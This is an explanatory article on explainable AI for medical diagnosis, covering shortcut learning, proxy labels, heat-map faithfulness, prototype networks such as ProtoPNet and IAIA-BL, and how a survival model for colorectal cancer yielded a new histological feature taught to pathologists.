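# Using model explanations to teach doctors and to correct models that rely on the wrong variables

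## What a diagnostic model learns, and what an explanation can show

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes a patient's data, such as an X-ray, a photograph of the skin, a slide of tissue or a hospital record, and estimates whether the patient has a disease or will come to harm. Most current models for medical images are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers. A network's rule for separating the sick from the healthy develops during training instead of being written by a programmer, so a developer can run the finished network on any image without knowing what in the image determines the answer. Explanation methods are attempts to identify what does.

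Doctors and developers have two reasons to want to know what a diagnostic model has learned. First, the model may have found a sign of disease that medicine has missed, and a good explanation could teach doctors to see it. For example, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) examines networks that predict poor blood sugar control and low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye, which no doctor can do. Second, the model may have picked up something that accompanies the diagnosis in one hospital's files but has no bearing on the patient's illness. An explanation then helps experts find the fault and remove it.

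### How training selects a cue

Developers start with a collection of cases. Each case has a target label, which is the recorded value the network has to predict (for instance, "pneumonia" in a radiologist's report). They run a case through the network and compute the loss, a number that grows with the difference between the output and the label. Then they shift the network's adjustable numbers slightly to lower the loss. They repeat this many times over the whole collection, then test the network on cases they held back at the start.

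Training strengthens the network's use of any pattern that lowers the loss by helping to predict the label, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with lungs or bacteria. A cue is a pattern in the input that a model or a doctor uses to make a prediction.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the consequence with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes. At least three rules fitted the training data: shape, position, and number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would choose shape, but nothing in the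 data favoured it over the other rules.

Which cue a model learns depends partly on the type of network. A convolutional network, long the standard type for images, could not have used position in this way, because its design makes its output largely independent of where an object sits. It also depends on how easy the cue is to learn. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, a network tends to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works, and the usual training algorithms tend to produce simple functions. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove the problem, because the added data generally contain the same misleading pattern.

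Their medical example is a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff place on the film, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. The token is a spurious signal, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and may fail elsewhere. Researchers call a model's reliance on such a signal shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

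### What the usual scores measure

Medical studies report performance with a few standard measures. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold above which a model's score counts as a positive result. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. Hazard ratios are used in survival studies, and kappa is used to measure how closely two doctors agree on what an image shows.

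| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | It flags 90 of 100 patients with pneumonia: 90% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease whom the model clears | It clears 80 of 100 patients without pneumonia: 80% |
| AUC | Chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect) | The sick patient scores higher in 85 of 100 such pairs: 0.85 |
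| Hazard ratio | Rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another | 10 deaths a year per 100 patients against 5 per 100: 2.0 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance: (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) | Two doctors agree on 80% of slides where chance alone gives 50%: 0.6 |

A spurious signal can raise these scores substantially. Suppose that hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 400 of them showing pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 50 of them showing pneumonia. A model that recognises only the hospital, and labels every X-ray from A as pneumonia, reaches a sensitivity of 89% (400 of 450), a specificity of 61% (950 of 1,550) and an AUC of 0.75. It would score about the same on held-back X-rays from these two hospitals. On X-rays from a third hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, because it could not tell them apart.

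Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, note that AUC, sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right, but not whether it is right for clinical reasons. Testing the model at another hospital helps, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still pass if the outside data contain the same shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) gave this warning in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, where they rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 X-ray model that was then common and traced most of its performance to shortcuts. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut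 learning. The concern now extends to large pre-trained networks, on which developers build many separate tools. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in the shared network can spread to all of those tools.

### Two routes to the wrong variable

In the pneumonia case, the labels recorded what the developers wanted the model to find, but the model predicted the labels from the wrong cue. A model can also go wrong without using a shortcut, because its label is a poor proxy (a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters).

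The standard example is a commercial risk-prediction program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019). The program predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them, and they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to a later analysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the disparity.

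A model trained on a proxy can still learn something close to the truth if the proxy differs from the true quantity only by random noise. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) identifies the danger as non-random error, as when spending understates illness in one group more than in another. A model may then predict the proxy well but the true quantity badly.

To fix a model that relies on a spurious signal, developers keep the label and change the data or the network, but if the label itself is a poor proxy, such as cost, they need a different label. An explanation of the model may give them little warning of a poor proxy, since each input that predicts cost can look medically sensible on its own.

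Some cases fall between the two. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) retells the example of an older model of death from pneumonia, which contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because doctors had treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, and those patients did better. The deaths were correctly recorded, and asthma is a real condition. But a hospital deciding whom to treat wants to know a patient's risk *without* the extra care, which the records don't contain. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) treats such gaps as a broader problem than poor proxies, one that better labels cannot fully fix.

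The data or the network itself can contain a spurious signal that the prediction doesn't depend on. A network represents each input as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a network for tissue slides. A classifier could tell from the embeddings which hospital a slide came from with an AUC of 0.948 before the embeddings were corrected, and 0.579 afterwards. The AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis hardly depended on the hospital information in the embeddings. To test whether a particular model relies on a cue, the review recommends changing the cue while keeping the clinical content the same, and checking whether the prediction changes.

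### The kinds of explanation

A heat map is an overlay marking the image regions that most influenced a prediction, as estimated by a method such as Grad-CAM, which works backwards from the predicted class to the network's last convolutional layer. It shows where those regions are, but not what about them mattered. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

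Representative cases are real examples that are typical of a class, a cluster or a feature that the model uses. They show what the model treats as alike. Some systems retrieve the past patients whose embeddings are closest to the new patient's, while prototype networks compare the new case with stored examples as part of making a prediction.

With named concepts, a doctor can check whether a model uses something medicine already has a word for, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule. In the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors, researchers collect images with and without the concept, find the direction in the embedding that separates the two sets, and count how often a step in that direction raises the model's score. The method can only test concepts that someone has proposed. Automated variants group similar image regions, but experts still have to work out what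 the groups mean.

A generator makes a counterfactual image by altering an image just enough to change the model's prediction. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, which uses photographs of the retina, the generator makes a healthy eye look diseased by adding lesions, while leaving the patient's blood vessels and optic disc unchanged.

Models that are transparent by design need no separate explanation. A short list of if-then rules or a simple points score shows how the model gets from input to output, and researchers noticed the asthma rule because it was in such a model. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models of this type, and disputes that they are less accurate. Her case is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables. For images, where deep networks made their largest gains, she claims only that some forms of transparency do not reduce accuracy.

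### What makes an explanation faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that readers easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. A heat map that highlights the tumour is plausible. To check whether it is also faithful, researchers can erase the regions it marks, which should change the prediction, and then erase the regions it leaves unmarked, which should not. A doctor's approval of the map cannot replace this test because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

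Heat maps have failed tests of this kind. Aktas and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively scrambled a network's learned numbers, and several widely used methods still produced similar maps. Those maps evidently depended more on edges and textures in the image than on anything the network had learned.

Rudin concludes that after-the-fact explanations must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation is an approximation but ask how faithful it is, for which models and which inputs. They would also test supposedly transparent models in the same way, because researchers had treated the attention weights of language models as a built-in explanation until experiments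 cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg's approach is more workable for teaching doctors or finding faults, because both can succeed if the method correctly identifies a single cue, even if it is wrong on other images.

A faithful explanation can look wrong. If a model for detecting collapsed lung relies on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, a faithful map will highlight the drain, and an auditor should welcome this because it exposes the flaw. But a faithful explanation does not show whether a cue is medically sound, because it describes the model rather than the disease.

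### Four kinds of cue

Someone therefore has to judge whether each cue is evidence of the disease and whether people already know about it. Lang and colleagues give examples of most combinations of the two answers. They trained an image generator alongside each diagnostic network, varied the generator's internal settings one at a time, and kept those that shifted the network's prediction most. They then showed the resulting counterfactual images to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists, who proposed what each change depicted and why it might help the network.

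Some cues were valid and already known to doctors. The cataract network responded to the spoke-shaped opacities that eye doctors look for, and the chest X-ray network responded to an enlarged heart. These findings teach doctors nothing new, but they help check that both the network and the explanation method work.

A cue is worth teaching if it is valid and doctors don't already know it. The closest candidate in the study was a paler eyelid margin, which raised the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. The panel suggested a link with disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes, but this remains a hypothesis because the method does not establish causes. The team advised against using the sign on its own for screening.

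Spurious cues that people can recognise need correcting. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, most likely because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. It also raised the network's estimate that the patient was female. A spurious cue can also be part of the patient's anatomy, which makes it harder to classify. Corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea, becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, yet in this network a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

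Spurious cues that nobody has recognised need correcting just as much as known ones, and are the hardest to find. The experts on Lang's panel could see some image changes that they could not explain. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) follows earlier work by the same team, which found that networks for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used the patient's sex and race through cues that people cannot see. The team detected these cues by comparing the maps that explained the disease prediction with maps that explained predictions of sex and race, and measuring how closely they lined up.

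## Building explanations from representative cases

Experts need to see a cue before they can judge it, and a group of cases can show them what several patients have in common. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) point out in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that doctors often recall typical cases when making a judgement, so this kind of explanation fits how they already work.

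Developers can add similar-case retrieval or a selection of typical cases to an existing model. A prototype network needs its own training, but it uses the cases it displays to calculate its prediction.

### Retrieving similar cases

To retrieve similar cases, a developer runs every image in an archive through the network once and stores the embeddings with the confirmed diagnoses. When a new image arrives, the program computes its embedding, measures the distance to each stored one, and displays the nearest few cases. The usual measure is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the new image was at (2, 0, 1). A past image at (1, 0, 2) would be at a squared distance of 2, and another at (2, 3, 1) at 9, so the program would show the first.

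Case retrieval is older than deep learning. *IAIA-BL*, a mammography paper by Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), cites a retrieval system for radiology from 1995. Retrieval is still the option that takes the least work, because it needs no retraining and a hospital can add new patients by computing their embeddings.

Its main weakness is that the network doesn't use the retrieved cases to make its prediction. The distance counts every number in the embedding equally, while the network's final layer may depend on only a few of them. If the final layer in the example used only the first number, the image at distance 9 would get exactly the same prediction as the new one, and the "nearest" image would not. A developer can fix this by basing the diagnosis on a vote among the nearest cases.

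### Selecting typical and atypical cases

Retrieval explains one patient at a time. An overview of a whole dataset, or of all the images that a model scores highly, requires a small selection of cases. Researchers looking for new signs in pathology slides often make this selection by clustering patches of tissue. Another method, MMD-critic, selects typical cases and also "criticisms", which are cases that the typical ones represent badly. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) lists MMD-critic among the methods that pick prototypes after training.

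MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. For a dataset of n cases x and a selection of m cases z, it is:

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each sum runs over all pairs. The kernel k equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The first term rises if the selected cases duplicate one another, the second lowers the total when the selection resembles the dataset, and the third is the same for every selection. MMD-critic adds one case at a time, choosing the one that lowers the total most.

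Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of skin lesions, of which six show one type, three show a second type, and one is unlike any other. If k is 1 for two lesions of the same type and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each type's share of the dataset and its share of the selection. The method first picks a lesion of the common type (MMD² = 0.26), then one of the second type (0.06), then another of the common type (0.016). As a criticism, it picks a case whose average similarity to the dataset differs most from its average similarity to the selection. Here that is the odd lesion, which makes up 10% of the dataset and none of the selection. A doctor who saw only the typical cases would not learn from them that such lesions exist.

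Which cases count as typical depends on the kernel. A selection made with a kernel that compares embeddings summarizes the model's representation of the patients, whereas one made by comparing the raw data describes the dataset and gives no information about the model.

Karolczak and Stefanowski note that methods like MMD-critic often struggle with medical records, which contain many irrelevant entries. A doctor who sees a typical patient's full record still has to guess which entries make the patient typical. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) addresses this problem with a statistical model that jointly estimates which cases belong in each cluster, which real case best represents it, and which features define it. A cluster of pneumonia patients might then be represented by one real patient, with the fever and low oxygen level marked as important. In experiments with participants,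 these explanations led to significantly better understanding than those of an earlier method.

The Bayesian Case Model can explain a new patient through one prototype or several, depending on a setting chosen in advance. According to *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018), which adapts the model to predict health outcomes, the sparse setting attributes all of a patient's features to a single prototype. The other setting can attribute different features to different prototypes, which seems to suit a patient with two illnesses better. The paper warns against interpreting the estimated proportions of each prototype, because the prototypes are not fixed.

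### Networks that predict by comparison

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet, a prototype network for images. A convolutional network converts the image into a grid of embeddings, one for each patch. Each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the patch at the smallest distance d and converts that distance into a similarity:

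similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A patch far from the prototype scores close to 0, and a perfect match scores about 9.2 when ε = 0.0001. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the similarities.

Training has three stages. In the first, the developers adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together and hold the final-layer weights at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the other classes. Besides the classification error, the loss includes a term that draws at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right class and another that pushes patches away from prototypes of the wrong classes.

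The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that every prototype corresponds to a piece of a real image that a person can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the leading class is far enough ahead. In the third stage, the developers tune the final weights and push those connecting a prototype to other classes towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning by elimination, such as "malignant, because it does not look benign".

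An invented example shows the arithmetic. A model for breast masses has two prototypes: a "spiculated margin", meaning an edge with fine spikes, which suggests cancer, and a "smooth margin", which suggests a benign mass. The closest patches of a new mammogram are at squared distances of 0.2 and 3, with ε = 0.0001:

- Spiculated margin: log(1.2 / 0.2001) ≈ 1.79, with a weight of +1
- Smooth margin: log(4 / 3.0001) ≈ 0.29, with a weight of −0.5
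- Malignancy score: 1.79 − 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 1.65
- Probability of malignancy, from the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−score): about 0.84

A radiologist can follow each step, and can object that the patch does not look spiculated.

ProtoPNet classified photographs of 200 bird species with an accuracy at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and slightly above it for two of the six base networks. When Barnett and colleagues applied ProtoPNet to breast masses in mammograms, its accuracy on validation images was high, but the regions it relied on did not correspond to the medical evidence.

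Their revised model, IAIA-BL, differs in three main ways. A radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and the loss penalizes any prototype that responds outside the marked area. Each similarity is an average over the 9 best-matching patches out of 196, instead of the single best match. The network first predicts the type of margin, then calculates the probability of cancer from the three margin scores alone. The table compares it with the original ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, an ordinary network without prototypes, on 78 test images.

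| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Share of the most highlighted pixels that lie inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Share that lie in the relevant part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

The models have nearly the same AUCs, but about half of the area that ProtoPNet's prototypes matched most strongly was outside the lesion. A prototype network can therefore rely on a spurious signal, as an ordinary network can, although its prototypes make this easier to notice.

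IAIA-BL predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information about the patients. The test was small and the confidence intervals overlap. Barnett and colleagues left out 620 of their 1,136 images, mostly because the edge of the mass was obscured, so the results cover only masses whose margins a doctor can describe. They argue that the margin evidence is more useful to a radiologist than the probability. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so lowering the estimate from 95% to 5% would not change the decision.

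### Prototypes for records and heart tracings

Karolczak and Stefanowski's recent MEDIC model applies prototype networks to tables of patient data instead of images. It learns cut-off points that divide each laboratory value into ranges, and groups a few features at a time into "parts", such as a moderate bilirubin level without an enlarged liver. It then compares the patient's parts with prototype parts from real records. Some of the learned cut-offs were close to clinical ones. For albumin, a blood protein, MEDIC set the lower limit at 3.7 g/dL, compared with a standard value of 3.5.

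Karolczak and Stefanowski tested MEDIC on three small public datasets and scored it by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. It scored 0.689 for cirrhosis outcomes, against 0.684 for the best competing model. It tied with two others at a perfect 1.0 on kidney disease and scored slightly below three of its four competitors on diabetes. These results suggest that using prototypes reduces accuracy only slightly on such data, but the datasets are too small to rank the models.

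*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning prototypes from electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) when few are labelled. ProtoPNet learns its prototypes from labelled cases, so a new diagnosis requires new training. ProtoSSL first learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs by training the network to give similar patterns of prototype scores to two ECGs from the same patient and dissimilar patterns to ECGs from different patients. For a new task, it calculates how much more strongly each prototype responds to ECGs with a diagnosis than to those without it, and uses these differences to assign 14 prototypes to each diagnosis. It then projects each assigned prototype onto a real ECG with that diagnosis. The assignment takes seconds, and the method worked with as few as 256 labelled ECGs.

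### Matches that a doctor would reject

Two cases with similar embeddings may not look alike to a person. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe a cirrhosis patient with an enlarged liver for whom MEDIC predicted death. All five best-matching prototypes specify a liver of normal size. The second-best match (similarity 0.846) has four conditions, and the patient fails three of them because the liver is enlarged and the cholesterol and copper levels are too low. Karolczak and Stefanowski present the case as an example of clinically sensible reasoning, but a doctor who checked the prototypes against the record would have reason to reject the explanation. Retrieval can go wrong in a similar way. The UNI network's embeddings of tissue slides revealed which hospital had prepared each slide, so the nearest cases might share a laboratory rather than a disease.

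People have to judge the matches to find out how common this is, and Song and colleagues argue that developers must measure it separately for each model. They adapted a study design from *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) and asked seven final-year medical students to assess 20 ECG cases without knowing which model each explanation came from. The students rated 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of prototypes learned directly from labels. They found the match between prototype and patient convincing in 82.9% of cases with ProtoSSL, compared with 67.9% with the label-trained prototypes. The p-value was 0.0156 on both measures, the lowest the test can produce with seven people, so every student must have favoured ProtoSSL.

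The model with the less convincing prototypes was more accurate, with an average AUC of 0.900 against 0.881 on the same dataset. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate the classes over patterns that people recognise as typical. Both models had diagnosed all 20 cases correctly, so the ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a wrong prediction. Testing that requires a reader study in which some predictions are wrong.

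Developers can address poor matches by using expert markings, as in IAIA-BL, or by deleting prototypes that show nothing medically relevant. Chen and colleagues found that when a prototype's nearest training patches came from several classes, it usually represented background, so these prototypes are easy to remove automatically. Sharing prototypes between classes makes a model smaller, but Song and colleagues report that an earlier user study found such a model, ProtoPool, significantly harder to interpret than ProtoPNet.

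### Similarity without a reason

Even when two masses match convincingly, a doctor may not know why. They may share a spiky margin, a similar density or the same image contrast, and the similarity score doesn't show which of these produced the match. A prototype network's final sum is transparent, but its embeddings come from an ordinary convolutional network that nobody can interpret directly.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each of ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. A developer can find out why an image matches a prototype by altering one visual property at a time, such as contrast or texture, and measuring how much the similarity falls. If changing the contrast removes the match but changing the margin has no effect, "spiculated margin" is the wrong name for the prototype.

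Another remedy is to give each prototype a single named attribute. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests two networks of this type, HierViT and Proto-Caps, on computer-drawn lung nodules. The drawing program controls six attributes, including roundness, spikes and size, and a known rule converts these into a disease score from 1 to 5. Researchers rarely know the correct reasons for a diagnosis in this much detail when they use real scans.

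Gallée and colleagues checked whether each displayed prototype had the same attribute value as the new nodule, and whether the prototypes alone were enough to reproduce the correct disease score. The prototypes matched 86% to 100% of nodules, depending on the attribute. Scores calculated from the prototypes were correct for 97.7% of nodules with HierViT and 98.8% with Proto-Caps. These figures are generous because, for most attributes and for the disease score, an answer one point off on the five-point scale counts as correct.

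A further test by Gallée and colleagues revealed a fault that these figures don't show. In the drawing program, roundness affects the disease score in one direction when a nodule has an internal structure and in the opposite direction when it doesn't. They varied roundness while holding the other attributes constant, and found that the models they tested followed this rule only for nodules without an internal structure. A model can therefore show prototypes with the right attributes and still combine those attributes wrongly. A model that fails on these drawings needs correcting. Because the drawings are far simpler than real scans, a model still needs testing on patients even if it passes.

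### Prototypes that do not settle the prediction

ProtoPNet's explanations usually show only the few prototypes with the highest similarities, although the prediction depends on all of them. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary network that tells royal penguins from emperor penguins. In one photograph, the "royal beak" prototype scores 8, an emperor's yellow neck patch scores 3, and the other three prototypes score 2 or less. After weighting, the totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, so the network predicts a royal penguin, and the explanation shows the beak. In a second photograph, the beak also scores 8, but the two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7, and the network predicts an emperor penguin by 137 to 115. The explanation still shows the beak because it is still the top match,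 even though the prediction has changed.

An Abductive Latent Explanation is a set of similarities that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the remaining similarities could take. To build one, the program adds prototypes one at a time, starting with the most similar, and checks the worst case after each addition. In the first photograph, the beak alone is not enough, because the other four prototypes could score anything up to 8. Adding the neck patch, which scores 3, means the other three prototypes can score at most 3, since they rank below it. The royal penguin now scores higher even in the worst case, 95 to 81, so the beak and the neck patch are a sufficient explanation. Soria and colleagues also offer geometric versions, which use the distance between a patch and one prototype to limit its possible distances to the others.

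Soria and colleagues applied the method to ProtoPNet models trained on seven collections of ordinary images. Ten prototypes were enough, on average, only for handwritten digits. Explaining correct predictions took an average of 37 prototypes on a collection with ten classes of object, and 217 on the bird photographs. Wrong predictions took 62 and 352, so an unusually long explanation could warn that a prediction is unreliable. But doctors are unlikely to read 200 prototypes. The researchers conclude that earlier claims about how interpretable these networks are need qualifying.

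They tested no medical images, and diagnostic models often have far fewer classes. IAIA-BL has only 11 prototypes, so a screen could show all 11 similarities and their weights, which together determine the margin scores exactly. The simplest remedy is therefore to keep the number of prototypes small, provided the model remains accurate.

### Showing real patients

Projection ties a prototype to a real patient's data, and retrieval may display a whole image with its diagnosis. Removing the name may not conceal the identity of a patient with a rare disease, an unusual implant or a recognisable face. Before releasing a tool, a hospital could ask an independent team to try to identify patients from the displayed cases and other available information.

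Retrieval carries the greater risk because any patient in the archive may appear on the screen. A hospital might therefore restrict it to staff who already have access to the records. A prototype network displays a small, fixed set of cases, so its developers can realistically ask each of those patients for consent. They can also show only the relevant patch or, as MEDIC does, a few ranges of values instead of the full record.

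A prototype can also be a synthetic patient. Bektaş and Gönen accept synthetic prototypes if the values are plausible, but they see a benefit in prototypes that correspond to real patients, because a doctor can look at the medical record. A developer who replaces a real prototype with a synthetic image should also replace the embedding stored in the network and test the model again. Otherwise the doctor sees one case while the model compares the patient with another. The developer also needs to check that the image generator has not reproduced a real patient from its training data.

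## Extracting a new diagnostic feature and teaching it to doctors

Representative cases can teach doctors something new if they show a pattern that a model relies on and medicine has not yet described. The fullest example comes from colon cancer. Researchers from Google and the Medical University of Graz extracted a visual pattern from a model that predicts survival, and two pathologists in Italy then learned to score it with an ordinary microscope. The work had six steps:

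1. Train a model to predict what happened to patients, rather than what doctors wrote about their images.
2. Cut the images into small patches and group the patches that look alike.
3. Find the groups that account for the model's scores.
4. Show patches from those groups to experts, who describe what the patches have in common.
5. Teach the pattern from examples and test whether people recognise it in new patches.
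6. Have doctors score new patients for the pattern and check whether their scores predict the outcome.

Whether there is anything new to find depends largely on the target label chosen in the first step. A model trained to reproduce pathologists' grades will mostly pick up the signs that pathologists already use. Wulczyn and Liu (2023) explain in *Learning from deep learning*, their account of the project for Google, that a model trained on survival can use anything in the tissue that correlates with survival. Such a model can also pick up features unrelated to the tumour, such as the quality of the slide scan.

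### Training on survival

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues studied patients who had surgery in Graz for stage II or III colorectal cancer. The cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes in stage III but not in stage II. Chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small subset of stage II patients and can have serious side effects, so doctors want to know which of these patients are at high risk.

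The development data consisted of 27,300 slides from 3,652 cases. The researchers knew how long each patient had lived and whether the cancer had caused their death. One network located the tumour on each slide. A second network took 16 random patches from the tumour regions of a case, computed an embedding for each, averaged the embeddings and turned the average into a single risk score. The researchers did not label which patches mattered or specify which features the second network should look for.

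The loss function compares patients with one another. For each patient i who died of the cancer, it uses the fraction

exp(f(Xᵢ)) / Σ exp(f(Xⱼ))

Here f(X) is the risk score for a patient's slides, and the sum runs over everyone the researchers were still following when patient i died, including patient i. Training adjusts the network to maximize the product of these fractions. Suppose three patients remain and one dies. If all three scored 0, the fraction is 1/3. If the patient who died scored 1 and the others 0, it is 2.72 / 4.72, or 0.58. The network therefore does best when it gives the highest scores to the patients who die first.

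The score predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.70 on 1,239 held-back cases from the same period and 0.69 on 738 cases from later years. These results are modest, but the score added predictive information beyond the standard pathology report. Adding it to nine known clinical features raised their combined AUC from 0.678 to 0.733 in the first set and from 0.683 to 0.721 in the second.

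### Finding the groups behind the score

Wulczyn and Liu write that the usual explanation methods were hard to apply to this model and gave no clear insight. The team instead asked which measurable features of a case could reproduce the model's score. They used linear regression and reported R², the share of the variation in the score that a set of features explains.

They began with the nine clinical features, including the depth of the tumour, its spread to lymph nodes, its grade and the patient's age. To get features that describe the tissue itself, they took 100,000 tumour patches and computed an embedding for each with a separate network that judges whether images look similar. They then grouped the embeddings into 200 clusters with the k-means algorithm, which starts with 200 centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings,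 and repeats until the groups stop changing. They could then describe each patient with 200 percentages, each giving the share of the tumour that fell into one cluster.

| Features used to reproduce the model's score | R², first validation set | R², later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nine clinical features | 18% | 18% |
| Ten selected clusters | 57% | 61% |
| All 200 clusters | 73% | 80% |

Most of what the model had learned was therefore visible in the tissue but missing from the clinical features. All the clusters together left between 20% and 27% of the variation unexplained, so the model may also use patterns they missed.

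R² is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The similarity network was trained on everyday photographs, not on pathology slides or survival data. Its clusters group patches that look alike, and the survival model may divide the tissue differently. A cluster can also correlate with the score only because it tends to occur in the same tumours as the real cue. Wulczyn and colleagues partly addressed this by running the survival model on individual patches. Patches from cluster 72 had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster and 1.03 for patches in which pathologists had marked cancer invading the vessels, an established warning sign. The model evidently responds to something inside the cluster 72 patches, but this doesn't show which part of a patch matters.

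The share of a patient's tumour in cluster 72 also predicted survival without the model. Its AUC was 0.66 in the first validation set and 0.68 in the later cases, close to that of the whole network.

### Giving the group a name

For each of the ten selected clusters, pathologists looked at the 15 patches closest to the cluster's centre, each from a different patient, without knowing the model's scores or the patients' outcomes. They filled in a form on the amount of tumour, fat, connective tissue and immune cells, graded the tumour, and described the patches in their own words. In cluster 72 they saw small clumps of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue) next to a substantial amount of fat. The team called this the tumour adipose feature, or TAF.

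TAF still predicted survival when Wulczyn and colleagues repeated the analysis only on tumours that had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, which pathologists already record as category T3. They checked this because there is fat outside the muscle, so tumour cells next to fat might only mean that the tumour has grown that far. They suggest that the feature may reflect obesity, fat cells helping the cancer, or an irregular tumour edge, but they can't tell which from their data.

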